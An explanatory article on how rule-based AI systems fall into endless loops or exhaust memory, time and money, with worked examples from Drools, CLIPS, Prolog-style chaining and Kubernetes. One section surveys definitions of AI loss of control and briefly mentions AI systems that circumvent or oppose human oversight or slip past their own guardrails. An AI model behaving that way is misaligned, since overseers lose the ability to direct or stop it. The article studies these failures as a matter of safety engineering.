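# Runaway reasoning in rule-based AI systems: endless loops, exhausted resources and safe shutdown

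## How rule-based AI systems reason, and what it means to lose control of one

A rule-based AI system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying explicit if-then rules to a store of facts. The approach took shape around 1965, when a Stanford group under Edward Feigenbaum introduced expert systems, programs that held a specialist's knowledge as rules. By the 1980s, according to LIMSWiki's *Expert system*, two-thirds of the Fortune 500 companies used them in daily business. The name went out of fashion in the 1990s, but software vendors such as SAP and Oracle later built the same technique into their business products, where it handles complicated logic that changes often.

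A rule-based AI system can keep applying rules forever even if its rules are sensible, its facts are right and every step is correct. It can also run for so long that it uses up the machine's memory or delivers its answer too late to be useful. Both failures are called runaway inference. Stopping the program can be a problem too if other systems depend on it or if its conclusions trigger actions such as opening valves or moving money.

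### A rule engine at work

The part of the system that applies the rules is the rule engine. Suppose one holds four facts:

- There is a fire in the kitchen.
- There is a fire in the office.
- The kitchen has a sprinkler.
- The office has a sprinkler.

It also holds two rules:

- Rule 1: if there is a fire in a room and that room has a sprinkler, then that sprinkler is on.
- Rule 2: if any sprinkler is on, then the water pump is on.

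The example adapts one in Apache KIE's *Drools rule engine*, the manual for a rule engine that many Java programs use. The engine first compares the rules with the facts. Rule 1 matches twice, once for each room, and rule 2 doesn't match because no sprinkler is on yet. The engine puts the two matches on a waiting list, called the agenda in both Drools and an older engine described in the *CLIPS User's Guide*, and chooses one. If it chooses the kitchen, it applies rule 1 there and adds a fifth fact to the store, that the kitchen sprinkler is on. Applying a rule once to particular facts is called a firing.

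Then the cycle starts again, with five facts. The agenda now holds rule 1 for the office and rule 2 for the kitchen sprinkler. If the engine fires rule 2, it adds the fact that the pump is on. Next it fires rule 1 for the office, and the office sprinkler is on. That gives rule 2 a second match, and the engine fires it, but the pump is on already and nothing changes. No match remains that the engine has not used, so it stops, after four firings and three new facts. (An engine normally fires a rule only once on the same unchanged facts. Otherwise rule 1 would switch on the kitchen sprinkler for ever.)

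In this example, firing the rules in any order produces the same seven facts. In other cases the order can matter, because rules can also change or delete facts. One firing can then remove another rule's match from the agenda before that rule fires. Drools therefore lets programmers give each rule a priority number, zero by default, and fires the highest first.

Forward chaining works from known facts to whatever follows from them, while backward chaining works from a question to the facts that would answer it. If the engine is asked "is the pump on?" with the same rules, it finds no stored fact that answers the question, so it searches for a rule with that conclusion. It finds rule 2, which requires a sprinkler that is on. There is no stored fact that a sprinkler is on either, but rule 1 concludes that one is if a room has both a fire and a sprinkler. The kitchen has both, so the answer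 is yes. The engine used two rules and never considered the office.

The textbook chapter *Control structures for rule-based systems* recommends, as a rule of thumb, backward chaining for problems with many facts and few possible conclusions, and forward chaining for those with few facts and many possible conclusions. It works through one set of nine rules both ways. Both runs reach the same final conclusion, but the forward run also proves an intermediate result that the backward run never needed. Forward chaining tends to waste effort on such unneeded results. The trouble with backward chaining is that a question can lead back to itself, as when a program tries to find someone's ancestors by first finding that same person's ancestors.

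### Where such systems run today

Rule-based systems are most visible in business software. Apache KIE lists checking mortgage eligibility, calculating mortgage premiums and sorting incoming email. For these jobs, the engine takes in data, runs its rules, returns a result and keeps none of the data. Other jobs keep facts from one run to the next. These include tracking parcels, diagnosing faults, verifying that market trades are legal, and monitoring a stock market and buying automatically. In these jobs, a mistake can build on earlier ones, and in automatic stock buying it also spends money.

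Network equipment and cloud services use rules to decide what to let through. A firewall checks each packet of data against an ordered list of conditions, and a cloud service checks each request to open a file or start a machine against an access policy in much the same way. Most of these rule sets are simple and quick, because a slow decision would hold up all the traffic behind it. Data-centre automation runs in a loop that is designed never to finish. A controller compares the state the operators want, such as ten running copies of a program, with the state it observes, acts on the difference, and compares again.

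Theorem provers, programs that construct or check mathematical proofs, apply rules of logic instead of business rules. They can search for a very long time because many rules may apply at each step, and most of them don't lead to a proof.

Language-model agents are the newest case, and they are only partly rule-based. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program sends the model a task, carries out any tool call in the reply (such as a web search or a file edit), adds the result to the text and sends it all back, repeating until a reply contains no tool call. No list of if-then rules determines what the model writes, but the program running the loop follows fixed rules, as an expert system does, and the loop can fail to end in the same way.

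### The halting problem

No program can inspect every possible rule set before use and correctly report whether it will ever stop. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that it has no general solution.

The computer scientist Christopher Strachey published a very short version of the argument in 1965, which egdaylight, a blogger on the history of computing, reproduces and corrects. Suppose someone has written a tester that takes any program, always finishes, and always reports correctly whether that program would stop. We could then write a contrary program that runs the tester on its own code. If the tester reports "stops", the contrary program goes into an endless loop, and if the tester reports "does not stop", it stops at once. Either report is wrong, so no tester that always finishes can be correct about every program.

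No program can correctly work out, for every program, whether it will stop. The function from programs to answers still exists, because every program either stops or does not, whether or not anyone can find out which. Strachey concluded that the function does not exist, and a reader named H. G. ApSimon objected in the same journal. The corrected argument is secure. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) had a theorem prover check every step of a proof, after supplying some of the definitions and intermediate results themselves.

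This theorem rules out a single method that can decide for every program whether it stops, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program does. In the sprinkler example, two rooms and two rules allow at most four different firings, and the engine never repeats one, so it stops after at most four firings. Software can also find such proofs, provided that it may sometimes return "unknown", and tools of this kind have handled real Windows device drivers. The theorem does matter for a language like that of Drools, where the action part of a rule can run ordinary Java code. A rule set there can contain any program, including those whose termination is hard to prove.

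The theorem also does not prevent anyone from cutting a program off. Shapiro and McKay's 1980 paper *Inference with Recursive Rules* describes a reasoning system whose cycles end when it has found the answer, when there are no more answers to find, or when it exceeds a bound on its resources. A clock outside the program can enforce the resource bound without any insight into the rules, whether or not the program would soon have stopped by itself. However, the operator may then not learn whether an answer existed.

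### What it means to lose control

Writers on AI safety do not agree on what loss of control is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the research group Apollo Research, found no usable consensus in the AI literature and no definition in defence, aviation or nuclear power that settled the matter. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes two of the most widely cited definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, while the International AI Safety Report defines it as systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

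Both definitions were written with powerful general-purpose models in mind, and the second is too strict for a rule engine. If an engine places bad trades for twenty minutes before somebody finds the right switch, nobody controls it during that time, even though recovery is possible. A simpler and more suitable test is that operators have lost control of a rule-based system when they can neither stop it nor confine its effects in the time available.

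The time available to intervene depends on how fast the harm builds up, and it can be very short. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a heating system whose thermostat runs once a day. Both the heater and the thermostat work, but the room can go cold between readings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a similar pattern in aviation, nuclear power and medical device accidents, where sophisticated systems outran their operators' ability to intervene in real time.

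Confining a system matters as much as being able to stop it. An endless loop that runs all night on an isolated test machine is a nuisance, but nobody has lost control of anything that matters. The same loop is much more serious in an engine that sends payments.

A system can meet this test without wanting anything. Barrett and colleagues borrow their approach from safety engineering, where an accident means that the controls have failed to keep a system within its safe limits. That can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. Their method lists four ways for a control action to go wrong: it is not taken when needed, it is taken when not needed, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. For example, a stop command might arrive ten minutes late or be lifted too soon.

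Runaway inference falls slightly outside the usual debate about loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure or trust, from active loss of control, in which a system's behaviour circumvents or opposes human oversight. Operators lose control of a looping rule engine because it is fast, or because they have connected it to things that must keep running, rather than because it opposes them. Passive loss of control may explain why they connected it to those things.

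A definition this modest risks making loss of control trivial. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that, under some definitions, a chatbot that slips past one of its own guardrails already counts. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so even a fishing net cast in the wrong part of the sea would count as a failure of control. Grading cases by severity addresses this problem. Apollo Research uses three bands: deviation, which causes harm short of national consequences; bounded loss of control, which is severe, and difficult but not impossible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent. Most runaway rule engines would fall in the lowest band, though one that ran part of a power grid might not.

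### Three different failures

Operators who say that a system "won't stop" may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

A run may never end, because rules can keep undoing each other's changes or keep creating new facts that trigger further rules. The only remedies are a proof in advance that the run will end or an interruption from outside. Some engines are meant to run indefinitely, though. Drools has an active mode in which the engine evaluates rules continually until another part of the program calls a halt. Apache KIE advises starting this mode in a separate thread (a strand of the program that runs alongside the rest), because otherwise the part that should call the halt would be stuck waiting. In such a system, the fault to look for is an engine that never settles between inputs.

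A run may also be certain to end but take too long to be useful. Checking whether a set of rules is consistent can mean trying every combination of true and false for the conditions in it. With 60 conditions there are about a billion billion combinations, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need some 36 years, so a proof that the search terminates is of no practical help. The acceptable time depends on the job. Four seconds doesn't matter in a monthly audit of trades but is far too long for a check that must come before each trade. Someone watching an engine that shows no output usually cannot tell a slow run from an endless one, and may give a hopeless run another hour or stop a good one a minute before it would have finished.

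Finally, a run's effects may continue after the operators stop it. In the Drools manual's fire example, the first run after a fire breaks out raises the alarm, turns on the sprinklers and ends. A later run, once the program has deleted the fires from the store of facts, cancels the alarm and turns the sprinklers off. If somebody shuts the engine down between the two runs, the water keeps running. None of the four rules printed in the manual turns a sprinkler off, although the sample output shows it happening, so a program with only those four rules would leave the water running even if the engine worked normally. Drools can automatically withdraw a fact that a rule added once the rule's conditions no longer hold, if the programmer wrote the rule to allow this. But the engine has to be running to do it, and the withdrawal changes only the engine's store of facts, so something else has to close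 a valve that is already open.

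## How a set of rules comes to run without end

In the sprinkler example, the engine stopped because it ran out of matches. An engine runs forever only if it keeps finding new matches, which rules can provide by undoing each other's changes, making the answer to a question depend on that same question, or creating new objects to reason about.

### Rules that undo each other

Suppose a heating controller holds two facts, that the room is at 20 degrees and that the heater is off. It also holds two rules:

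- Warm rule: if the room is below 21 degrees and the heater is off, switch the heater on.
- Save rule: if the room is above 19 degrees and the heater is on, switch the heater off.

The run then goes as follows:

1. The warm rule matches and the save rule does not. The engine fires the warm rule and replaces the fact "the heater is off" with "the heater is on".
2. Now only the save rule matches. The engine fires it, and the heater is off.
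3. The facts are back where they began, so the warm rule matches again.

This is oscillation: between 19 and 21 degrees, both rules apply and each undoes the other. The room won't warm up in time to end the loop, because an engine can fire rules thousands of times a second and the temperature barely changes in that time. At 18 or 22 degrees the same two rules work correctly, with at most one firing, so a test at either temperature would find nothing wrong. If the author had swapped the two numbers, so that the heating turned on below 19 and off above 21, the rules would work as an ordinary thermostat, which does nothing at 20.

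The sprinkler engine never fired a rule twice on the same unchanged facts. Engine designers call this defence refraction, after the short period in which a nerve cell that has fired cannot fire again. The *CLIPS User's Guide* demonstrates it with a rule that prints "quack" if there is a duck. The first run prints one quack, and a second run prints nothing even though the duck is still there. But if the user deletes the duck and adds it again, CLIPS treats it as a new fact and the rule fires once more. In the heater example, every firing deletes one heater fact and adds another, so the warm rule never matches the same "heater is off" fact twice and refraction does not block it.

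Some engines use a stricter form. According to W3C's *Conflict Resolution Strategies*, a wiki page where vendors described their products, a rule in ILOG JRules that has fired on a match can fire on it again only if one of its conditions has become false in between. This prevents some loops. For example, *Infinite loops*, a page in Progress' manual for the Corticon rule engine, describes a rule that adds 1 to a cargo's weight whenever the weight is 0 or more. The condition stays true after each firing, so the strict form would let the rule fire only once, while an engine that lets a rule trigger itself would keep adding 1 forever. The strict form doesn't stop the heater loop, though, because the warm rule makes its own condition false by switching the heater on, and the save rule makes it true again.

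The choice between the two forms can also change the result of a run that ends. W3C's *PRD Refraction Repeatability* gives the example of a rule that raises an architect's salary by 10 percent if it is below 100. Starting from 80, a strict engine gives one raise, to 88. An engine that counts the changed salary as new gives three raises, to about 106. The right result depends on what the rule's author intended.

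Rule engines handle refraction differently, and the term itself has more than one meaning. Mark Proctor (2010), a developer of Drools, wrote to a W3C working group that Drools, Jess and CLIPS did not implement refraction. He meant strict refraction, while the CLIPS manual uses the word for a looser form. He explained that the engines instead had a setting called no-loop, which stops a rule's own firing from putting it back on the agenda. Setting no-loop on both heater rules does not stop the loop, because each rule reactivates the other.

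Drools also has a broader setting, lock-on-active. Red Hat's *Rule Attributes* explains that once a group of rules becomes active, no rule in it with this setting can be activated again. That would end the heater's loop after one firing, but it would also block useful chains of rules. If both sprinkler rules were in one group with this setting, the pump rule would not fire, because it gets its match only after a sprinkler comes on.

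Upgrading the engine can also start a loop, even when the rules stay the same. Red Hat's *Modification of properties even outside "modify" block causes re-evaluation loop* describes a pair of rules that ran successfully on release 7.10.0 of its decision software but re-evaluated endlessly on 7.10.1 and later. The newer releases reacted to a kind of change that the older one ignored.

### Questions that lead back to themselves

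Backward chaining can loop without changing a single fact. Suppose Ana supervises Ben, Ben supervises Cal, and the engine holds two rules:

- Direct rule: X outranks Y if X supervises Y.
- Chain rule: X outranks Y if X outranks some manager M, and M supervises Y.

Both rules are true. When somebody asks who outranks Cal, the engine tries the rules in order, checks each rule's conditions from left to right, and follows one line of reasoning to its end before trying another, as the logic programming language Prolog does.

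1. The direct rule gives the first answer, Ben.
2. The chain rule begins with "X outranks M". The engine does not know X or M yet, so it has to find out who outranks whom.
3. The direct rule supplies the pair Ana and Ben. Ben supervises Cal, so Ana is the second answer.
4. The chain rule also applies to the question of who outranks whom, and it again begins by asking who outranks whom. The engine goes one level deeper, finds the same pairs, gets nothing new from them, and goes deeper again.

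The engine has given both correct answers but will never finish. Hexlet's *An infinite loop* reproduces the textbook exercise behind this example, in which a character called Louis Reasoner retypes a working rule with its conditions in the wrong order.

The fix is to swap the conditions, so that X outranks Y if some M supervises Y and X outranks M. The engine now looks up who supervises Cal and finds Ben, then searches for who outranks Ben and finds Ana, then searches for who outranks Ana. Nobody supervises Ana, so the run ends. The two versions are logically equivalent, but the second one ends because each search concerns a particular person one step higher in a hierarchy that has a top.

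The order of the rules also matters. If the chain rule came first in Louis's version, the engine would enter the endless loop before trying the direct rule and would give no answer. With the direct rule first, a user who wants only one answer gets it and never notices the loop.

Reordering cannot fix every rule. The web edition of the same textbook, *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, published by Source Academy, has a database containing the fact that Minnie is married to Mickey, and a rule that X is married to Y if Y is married to X. To find whom Mickey is married to, the engine looks for who is married to Mickey. The stored fact answers that, but the rule applies too, and leads back to whom Mickey is married to. The rule has one condition, so there is nothing to swap. (Forward chaining copes easily here. It adds the fact that Mickey is married to Minnie, finds that the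 reverse is already stored, and stops.)

Even a well-ordered rule can loop if the data contain a circle. If someone mistakenly enters Ana as her own supervisor, a system looking for who outranks Ana will look for who outranks her supervisor, who is also Ana, and so repeat the same search. *An analysis of loop checking mechanisms for logic programs* (Bol, Apt and Klop, 1991) gives a two-rule program that finds which points can be reached by following links. Point *a* links to itself and to *b*, and *b* links to *c*. The program correctly answers that *a* leads to *b*, but loops forever when asked whether *a* leads to *c*.

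Early AI languages left this problem largely to the programmer. *Using Active Connection Graphs for Reasoning with Recursive Rules* (McKay and Shapiro, 1981) describes a command in MicroPLANNER that checked whether the engine was already using the same rule on the same values. The check worked, but programmers had to add it themselves and might not notice that their definitions were circular. Other systems limited how deep a line of reasoning could go, which also cut off any correct answer beyond the limit.

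McKay and Shapiro's system, first described in 1980, allows loops in the reasoning but controls what passes around them. When a question comes up that the engine is already working on, the engine connects the new request to the work in progress instead of starting again. The request then receives all the answers found so far and any found later. The engine keeps a list of the answers to each question and passes each answer on only once.

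Their worked example has two rules: a parent is an ancestor, and an ancestor's ancestor is an ancestor. It stores two parent facts (Bill is John's parent, and John is Mary's) and three ancestor facts (Bill is Bob's ancestor, John is Mary's, and Mary is Sarah's). Asked for all ancestors, the system starts with the three stored ancestor pairs and combines two of them to find that John is Sarah's ancestor. It then takes in the parent facts. The first gives a new pair, Bill as John's ancestor. The second gives John as Mary's ancestor, which the system already has, so it drops the duplicate. From the new pair, the system finds that Bill is also an ancestor of Mary and Sarah. It then finds nothing new and stops with seven pairs. It had to stop because five people can form at most 25 ordered pairs and the system processes each pair only once.

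At the same 1980 conference, Naqvi and Henschen's *Performing Inferences over Recursive Data Bases* (1980) proposed removing the circle altogether by detecting a recursive definition and generating an equivalent program that has no recursion and a clear stopping condition. Shapiro and McKay noted that their own approach did not need to recognise circles at all. They also noted that if the rules generate infinitely many new objects, the process ends only if the user asked for a finite number of answers. Later logic languages adopted the idea of storing and reusing answers, which they call tabling.

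### Rules that create new objects

The smallest example needs one fact and one rule. *Radial Restraint* (Grosof and Swift, 2013) gives them as p(0) and "if p(X) then p(s(X))". If p means "is a number" and s(X) means "the number after X", they are a sensible definition of the counting numbers. A forward-chaining engine starts from p(0) and adds p(s(0)), then p(s(s(0))), and so on without end. Every conclusion is true, and no rule removes a fact. Refraction does not help because each firing uses a new fact.

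Backward chaining can answer some questions about these rules in a few steps. To check p(s(s(0))), the engine removes one s at a time and reaches p(0) after two steps. If asked which things are numbers, though, it has an endless list of answers to produce. With the reversed rule, "p(X) if p(s(X))", a backward-chaining engine asked about p(0) looks for p(s(0)), then p(s(s(0))), and never stops unless a stored fact settles the question. A forward-chaining engine given only p(0) finds no match and stops at once. Source Academy's edition calls a rule of this form diabolical and uses it to show that no general scheme can reliably keep a system from following infinite paths.

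The s in these rules is a function, a way of building new names from old ones. Grosof and Swift point out that mainstream databases and business-rule systems avoid functions because they make the set of possible objects infinite. Ordinary arithmetic can have the same effect. Corticon's cargo rule contains no s, but it produces a new weight each time it fires.

Rules can also create objects without naming them. *Answering Path Queries under Linear and Guarded Existential Rules* (Baget, Bienvenu and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule that every person has a parent who is a person. Given one person, the engine has to add a placeholder for the parent. The placeholder is also a person and needs a parent, so one fact leads to infinitely many people.

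Whether such a run ends can depend on whether the engine checks, before creating anything, if what the rule requires already exists. *Revisiting Chase Termination for Existential Rules and their Extension to Nonmonotonic Negation* (2014) gives a rule that we can read as "every employee reports to an employee who reports to themselves". Starting from one employee, Eve, the engine creates Boss 1, who reports to Boss 1. Boss 1 is also an employee, so an engine without the check applies the rule again and creates Boss 2, then Boss 3, without end. An engine with the check stops after creating Boss 1, because Boss 1 already reports to a suitable boss, Boss 1. The check doesn't stop the parent rule from running forever, because the newest person never has a parent yet.

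The paper also gives a case where this check fails. One rule creates two objects. The second can do everything the first can and also satisfies a later rule by itself. The first does not satisfy that rule, and an infinite chain grows from it. An engine that removes redundant objects as it goes would delete the first one and stop. In *Acyclicity Notions for Existential Rules and Their Application to Query Answering*, Cuenca Grau, Horrocks and colleagues (2014) trace the danger to rules that create objects and trigger each other in a circle. They also recall that no program can decide in every case whether such a run will end.

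A question can sometimes be answered even when the rules produce infinitely many conclusions. Baget and colleagues study, among others, rules with a single condition, such as the parent rule. With these rules, what follows from a new object depends only on the fact that introduced it, so the same pattern repeats with new names. Their method uses this repetition to avoid building the whole infinite set. As the data grow, questions about paths through the data fall in the same difficulty class as they would with no rules.

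### When repetition reveals a loop

An oscillating engine returns to an earlier state, which makes the loop detectable. A store of 20 yes-or-no facts has 1,048,576 possible states, so a run with more steps than that must have repeated one. If the engine always makes the same choice in the same state and no new data arrive, a single exact repeat proves that it will cycle forever.

The comparison has to cover everything that affects the engine's next choice, including the agenda, and ignore labels that change without affecting that choice. CLIPS numbers its facts, so a checker that compared the numbers would treat two otherwise identical "heater is off" facts as different.

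Comparing each state with every earlier one soon takes a lot of time and memory. A more efficient method saves only one state at a time, replacing it after steps 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. The gaps keep growing, so one will eventually be longer than the loop, and a state will then match the saved one. In the heater example, the checker saves "on" after step 1 and finds a match after step 3. The method may take more steps to detect longer loops.

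If new data keep arriving, a repeated state does not prove that the rules are in an endless loop. A heating system that switches on every morning and off every night repeats the same states daily and is working correctly.

Backward chaining is harder to check, because the engine's state includes a list of conditions still to verify. In Louis's version of the chain rule, each round adds another "and M supervises" to the list, so it grows for ever and never repeats, even though the company has only three people. The engine can instead compare single questions and drop any that it is already working on. Source Academy's edition sets this as an exercise, and it works for the Minnie and Mickey example.

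Bol and colleagues show how this can lose correct answers. Their example is abstract, but we can restate it with alarms:

- The alarm in room 0 is ringing, and somebody is in room 1.
- If the alarm in any room is ringing, the alarms in all rooms are ringing.
- If a room has a ringing alarm and somebody in it, evacuate.

To decide whether to evacuate, the engine looks for a room with a ringing alarm. It finds room 0, which is empty. It then tries the second rule, which also requires a room with a ringing alarm. This looks like the question the engine is already working on, so the checker drops it, and the engine concludes that no evacuation is needed. That conclusion is wrong, because the ringing alarm in room 0 means that the alarm in room 1, which is occupied, is ringing too.

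Bol and colleagues proved that no single test of this kind can keep all the answers and cut off every endless run for every program, even if the programs have no functions. They did find tests that do both for limited classes of program, one of which includes their own program for following links. McKay and Shapiro's method avoids the alarm error because it gives the repeated question the answer already found, room 0, instead of dropping the question. The engine can then work out that room 1's alarm is ringing.

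Rules that create new objects can run forever without repeating a state. The parent rule, for example, adds a person to the store every time it fires, so no two states are the same. A growing store doesn't prove that a run is endless either, because the store also grows during a long run that will finish. *Do Repeat Yourself (2023)* instead gives conditions on the rules themselves that are sufficient to prove that a set of object-creating rules will not terminate. A rule set that doesn't meet these conditions may still run forever.

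A 64-bit counter has finitely many values, so if it wraps round at the top, it must eventually return to an earlier one. But if a rule fires a million times a second and adds one each time, that takes more than half a million years.

### Sensible rules, written separately

The two heater rules look foolish side by side, but different people could easily write them months apart, one to keep the office comfortable and the other to cut the energy bill. Progress warns that people often introduce loops by accident, and that the rule author may not be able to tell when the engine has entered one. According to its manual, a good sign of a loop is that the run takes longer than expected.

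Rules can also trigger each other through their effects outside the engine. *AutoIoT (2024)*, a paper on generating home automation rules with language models, includes two rules that interact through a room's temperature. One turns on the air conditioner, set to 24 degrees, when the temperature is above 30. The other turns on the heater when it is below 25. On a hot day the air conditioner cools the room to 24, which starts the heater, and if the heater then warms the room above 30, the first rule applies again. Finding this loop requires considering how the devices change the room's temperature as well as reading the rules.

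According to *SHACR (2026)*, non-experts typically write each smart-home rule for one narrow purpose, and problems start when several rules share a device or sensor. In its example, three rules at an apartment entrance together leave the home unsecured, although no single rule is the immediate cause. This is a wrong result, not a loop, but both can arise from rules in combination, and testing the rules one at a time would miss them. Testing combinations quickly becomes laborious, since a hundred rules make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

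Professional systems can also loop endlessly. *Kivi (2023)* describes Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines using controllers that work independently on the same objects. The scheduler can place copies of a program on preferred machines, and the descheduler can evict a copy if an identical one is on the same machine. If there is only one preferred machine, the scheduler puts two copies there, the descheduler evicts one, another controller creates a replacement to restore the number of copies, and the scheduler puts it on the preferred machine again. Each controller works as intended, and a check inside any one of them would cover only part of the loop.

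Rules belonging to competitors can also form an endless loop. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found an out-of-print book about flies on sale at Amazon for more than a million dollars. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), one seller's program set its price at 99.83 percent of a rival's, while the rival's program set its price at 127 percent of the first seller's. Undercutting a rival slightly is an ordinary strategy. Charging more could also make sense for a seller who had no copy and would have to buy the rival's copy to fill an order. Together, the two rules raised both prices by about 27 percent a round, enough to take a $100 book past $20 million in 52 rounds. Because no price recurred, a check for repeated states would not have detected the loop, but an upper limit on price would have stopped it. In Eisen's account, which the AI Incident Database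 reproduces, neither program had a sanity check on its prices. The price reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April before a seller noticed.

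## How reasoning that would end can exhaust the machine first

A 64-bit counter that stops at its maximum value is certain to end but takes far too long to be useful. A rule engine can implement one with 64 yes-or-no facts, treated as the digits of a binary number, and one rule per digit: if this digit is off and every digit to its right is on, switch it on and switch off all the digits to its right. Starting with every digit off, exactly one rule matches at a time, and each firing adds one to the number. Once all 64 digits are on, no rule matches and the engine stops. This takes about 18 billion billion firings (2^64), or about 585 years at a billion firings a second.

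Few people would write such a counter by accident. Ordinary rules and searches more often exhaust the machine because the number of cases to examine grows too fast, a problem known as combinatorial explosion.

### How the cases multiply

A planner is a program that searches for a series of actions leading to a goal. If it has 10 possible actions at each of 12 steps, there are 10^12 (a trillion) paths, and checking them all at a million a second takes eleven and a half days. With 15 steps, it takes almost 32 years. A machine ten times faster can search only one step further in the same time.

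Matching a single rule can take just as much computation. Suppose a bank wants to catch money that travels in a circle, and writes the rule "if A pays B, B pays C, C pays D and D pays A, raise an alarm". Each of the four conditions could match any stored payment, so 1,000 payments give up to 1,000^4 combinations, again a trillion. A fifth condition would multiply that by another thousand. *Automated Hybrid Grounding Using Structural and Data-Driven Heuristics* (2025) gives a similar formula for systems that write out a copy of each rule for every combination of objects. The number of copies grows as the number of objects raised to the number of variables (blanks such as A and B) in the rule.

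Good engines avoid most of this work. An engine that indexes payments by payer can look up B's payments directly instead of trying all 1,000. If every account makes two payments, the engine has 1,000 candidates for the first payment, 2,000 for the first two together, 4,000 for the first three and 8,000 for all four. The saving depends on the data, though, and is much smaller for some problems.

One of these is working out how to assemble a large electronic system, which may have 30,000 modules to fit into frames and racks. In *Investigating the Grounding Bottleneck for a Large-Scale Configuration Problem*, Semmelrock and Friedrich (2026) tested a simplified version that Siemens devised, in which things go into cabinets and cabinets into rooms. They used answer set programming, in which the user writes rules that a solution must obey and a solver looks for one. Most such solvers write out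 all the copies of the rules before they start to search.

One rule in the test keeps things in numerical order across the cabinets, so it compares two things and two cabinets at a time. With 400 things and 80 cabinets, that rule alone has about 250 million copies. With 30,000 things and 6,000 cabinets, it has about 8 million billion. On a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, the standard solvers managed about 400 things within an hour. Semmelrock and Friedrich extrapolated that 30,000 things would need more than 5 exabytes (5 billion gigabytes) of memory and more than 10,000 years. This estimate is very rough because 30,000 is 75 times the largest measured case, but the job would still be out of reach if the estimate were a thousand times too high.

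Better methods could handle larger problems. A solver that wrote out copies only as the search needed them, guided by hints from the programmers, reached about 2,100 things. Adding one person's things at a time reached 2,850, and a method that also skipped choices already ruled out by earlier placements reached 6,200. Even 6,200 is only about a fifth of the size of a large real system, and the test left out cables and most technical constraints. The test problem for the last two methods was also one where the solver never has to undo an earlier placement.

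The number of variables per rule usually matters more than the number of rules. In *Grounding Rule-Based Argumentation Using Datalog*, Diller, Gaggl and colleagues (2025) generated random rule sets and expanded each over databases of up to 655,584 facts, with limits of 20 minutes and 32 gigabytes. With at most three variables per rule, their program finished 16 of 20 runs with ten rules and 15 of 20 with eighty. With ten rules of up to 13 variables, it finished only 5 of 20. They expect most real rules to need no more than four or five variables. The number of rules can still matter in that range, because the program finished 3 of 20 runs with 160 rules of up to five variables.

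### Deciding what to ignore

One remedy is to consider only what is relevant, but finding out what is relevant also takes work. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates this with three robots in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls out the wagon that holds the battery. R1 knows that the bomb is on the same wagon, but does not work out that the bomb will come too.

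The designers build a robot, R1D1, that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The next model, R2D1, can label consequences as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb explodes.

R2D1 fails because it has to derive each consequence before it can dismiss it. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who pointed out that a logical system given statements about relevance still derives all the unwanted conclusions, plus new ones about their irrelevance. Dennett argues that a system needs to ignore most of what it knows without examining it first. The bank's index does this in a small way, since the engine never looks at payments from other accounts. But a programmer had to know in advance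 that the engine should look up payments by payer, and no such index would have led R1 to consider the bomb.

### Which resource gives out first

Suppose the bank's engine has no index and checks a million combinations a second. If it doesn't store them, the search occupies a processor for eleven and a half days. If it stores each one in 100 bytes, it fills 32 gigabytes of memory in a little over five minutes. Backward chaining that follows one line of reasoning at a time therefore tends to run out of time, while forward chaining, which stores its conclusions, is more likely to run out of memory.

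Harder problems can also make a program run out of memory instead of time. In Diller and colleagues' tests with ten rules, every failure with up to five variables was a time-out, but with up to 13 variables, ten of the fifteen failures were from lack of memory. A program that saves memory can run out of time instead. One tool that Semmelrock and Friedrich tried saves memory by moving work from expanding the rules to the search. It solved the problem for 50 things but ran out of time at 100.

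An operator sees something different in each case:

- **Processor time.** The program gets slower but reports no error. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, a program that reaches its processor limit is slowed down, and the system does not end it for using too much.
- **Memory.** The program may run normally and then vanish. The operating system can kill a program that exceeds its memory limit, and Kubernetes may then restart it. If the engine loads the same facts again, it will probably die again at about the same point. Google Cloud lists the signs to look for, the label "OOMKilled" (for "out of memory") and exit code 137. It also warns of kills that Kubernetes doesn't notice, when the system kills a helper process while the main one keeps running. The application then returns errors although it appears to be up.
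- **Storage.** An engine that logs 200 bytes per firing, at 100,000 firings a second, fills a one-terabyte disk in about 14 hours. The first complaint may come from another program on the same machine that can no longer save its files.
- **A paid service.** If a rule looks up a credit record at one cent a time, 100 lookups a second cost $86,400 a day. The machine is barely busy, and the first sign may be the bill, or a refusal from the supplier when the account reaches its limit.

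These signs often mislead, because one shortage causes another. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a program that spends too much processor time clearing unused memory. Its requests take longer, so more of them are in progress at once and they use more memory. That leaves less room for the cache, which stores recent answers for reuse, so the program sends more requests to a second system, which fails. The operators see that failure, but are unlikely to trace its cause during the outage if a different team runs the second system. Google advises testing systems under overload, because it is otherwise very hard to predict which resource will run out.

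### What happens to the neighbours

Programs on the same machine share its processors and memory, so a runaway engine can bring down other working programs. Kubernetes' *Reserve Compute Resources for System Daemons* explains that, by default, the programs it places on a machine can use all of its capacity. They compete with the machine's own services, including the one that lets engineers log in remotely. If the whole machine runs short of memory, every program on it is at risk, and the machine may go offline for a while. An operator trying to stop the engine may be unable to log in.

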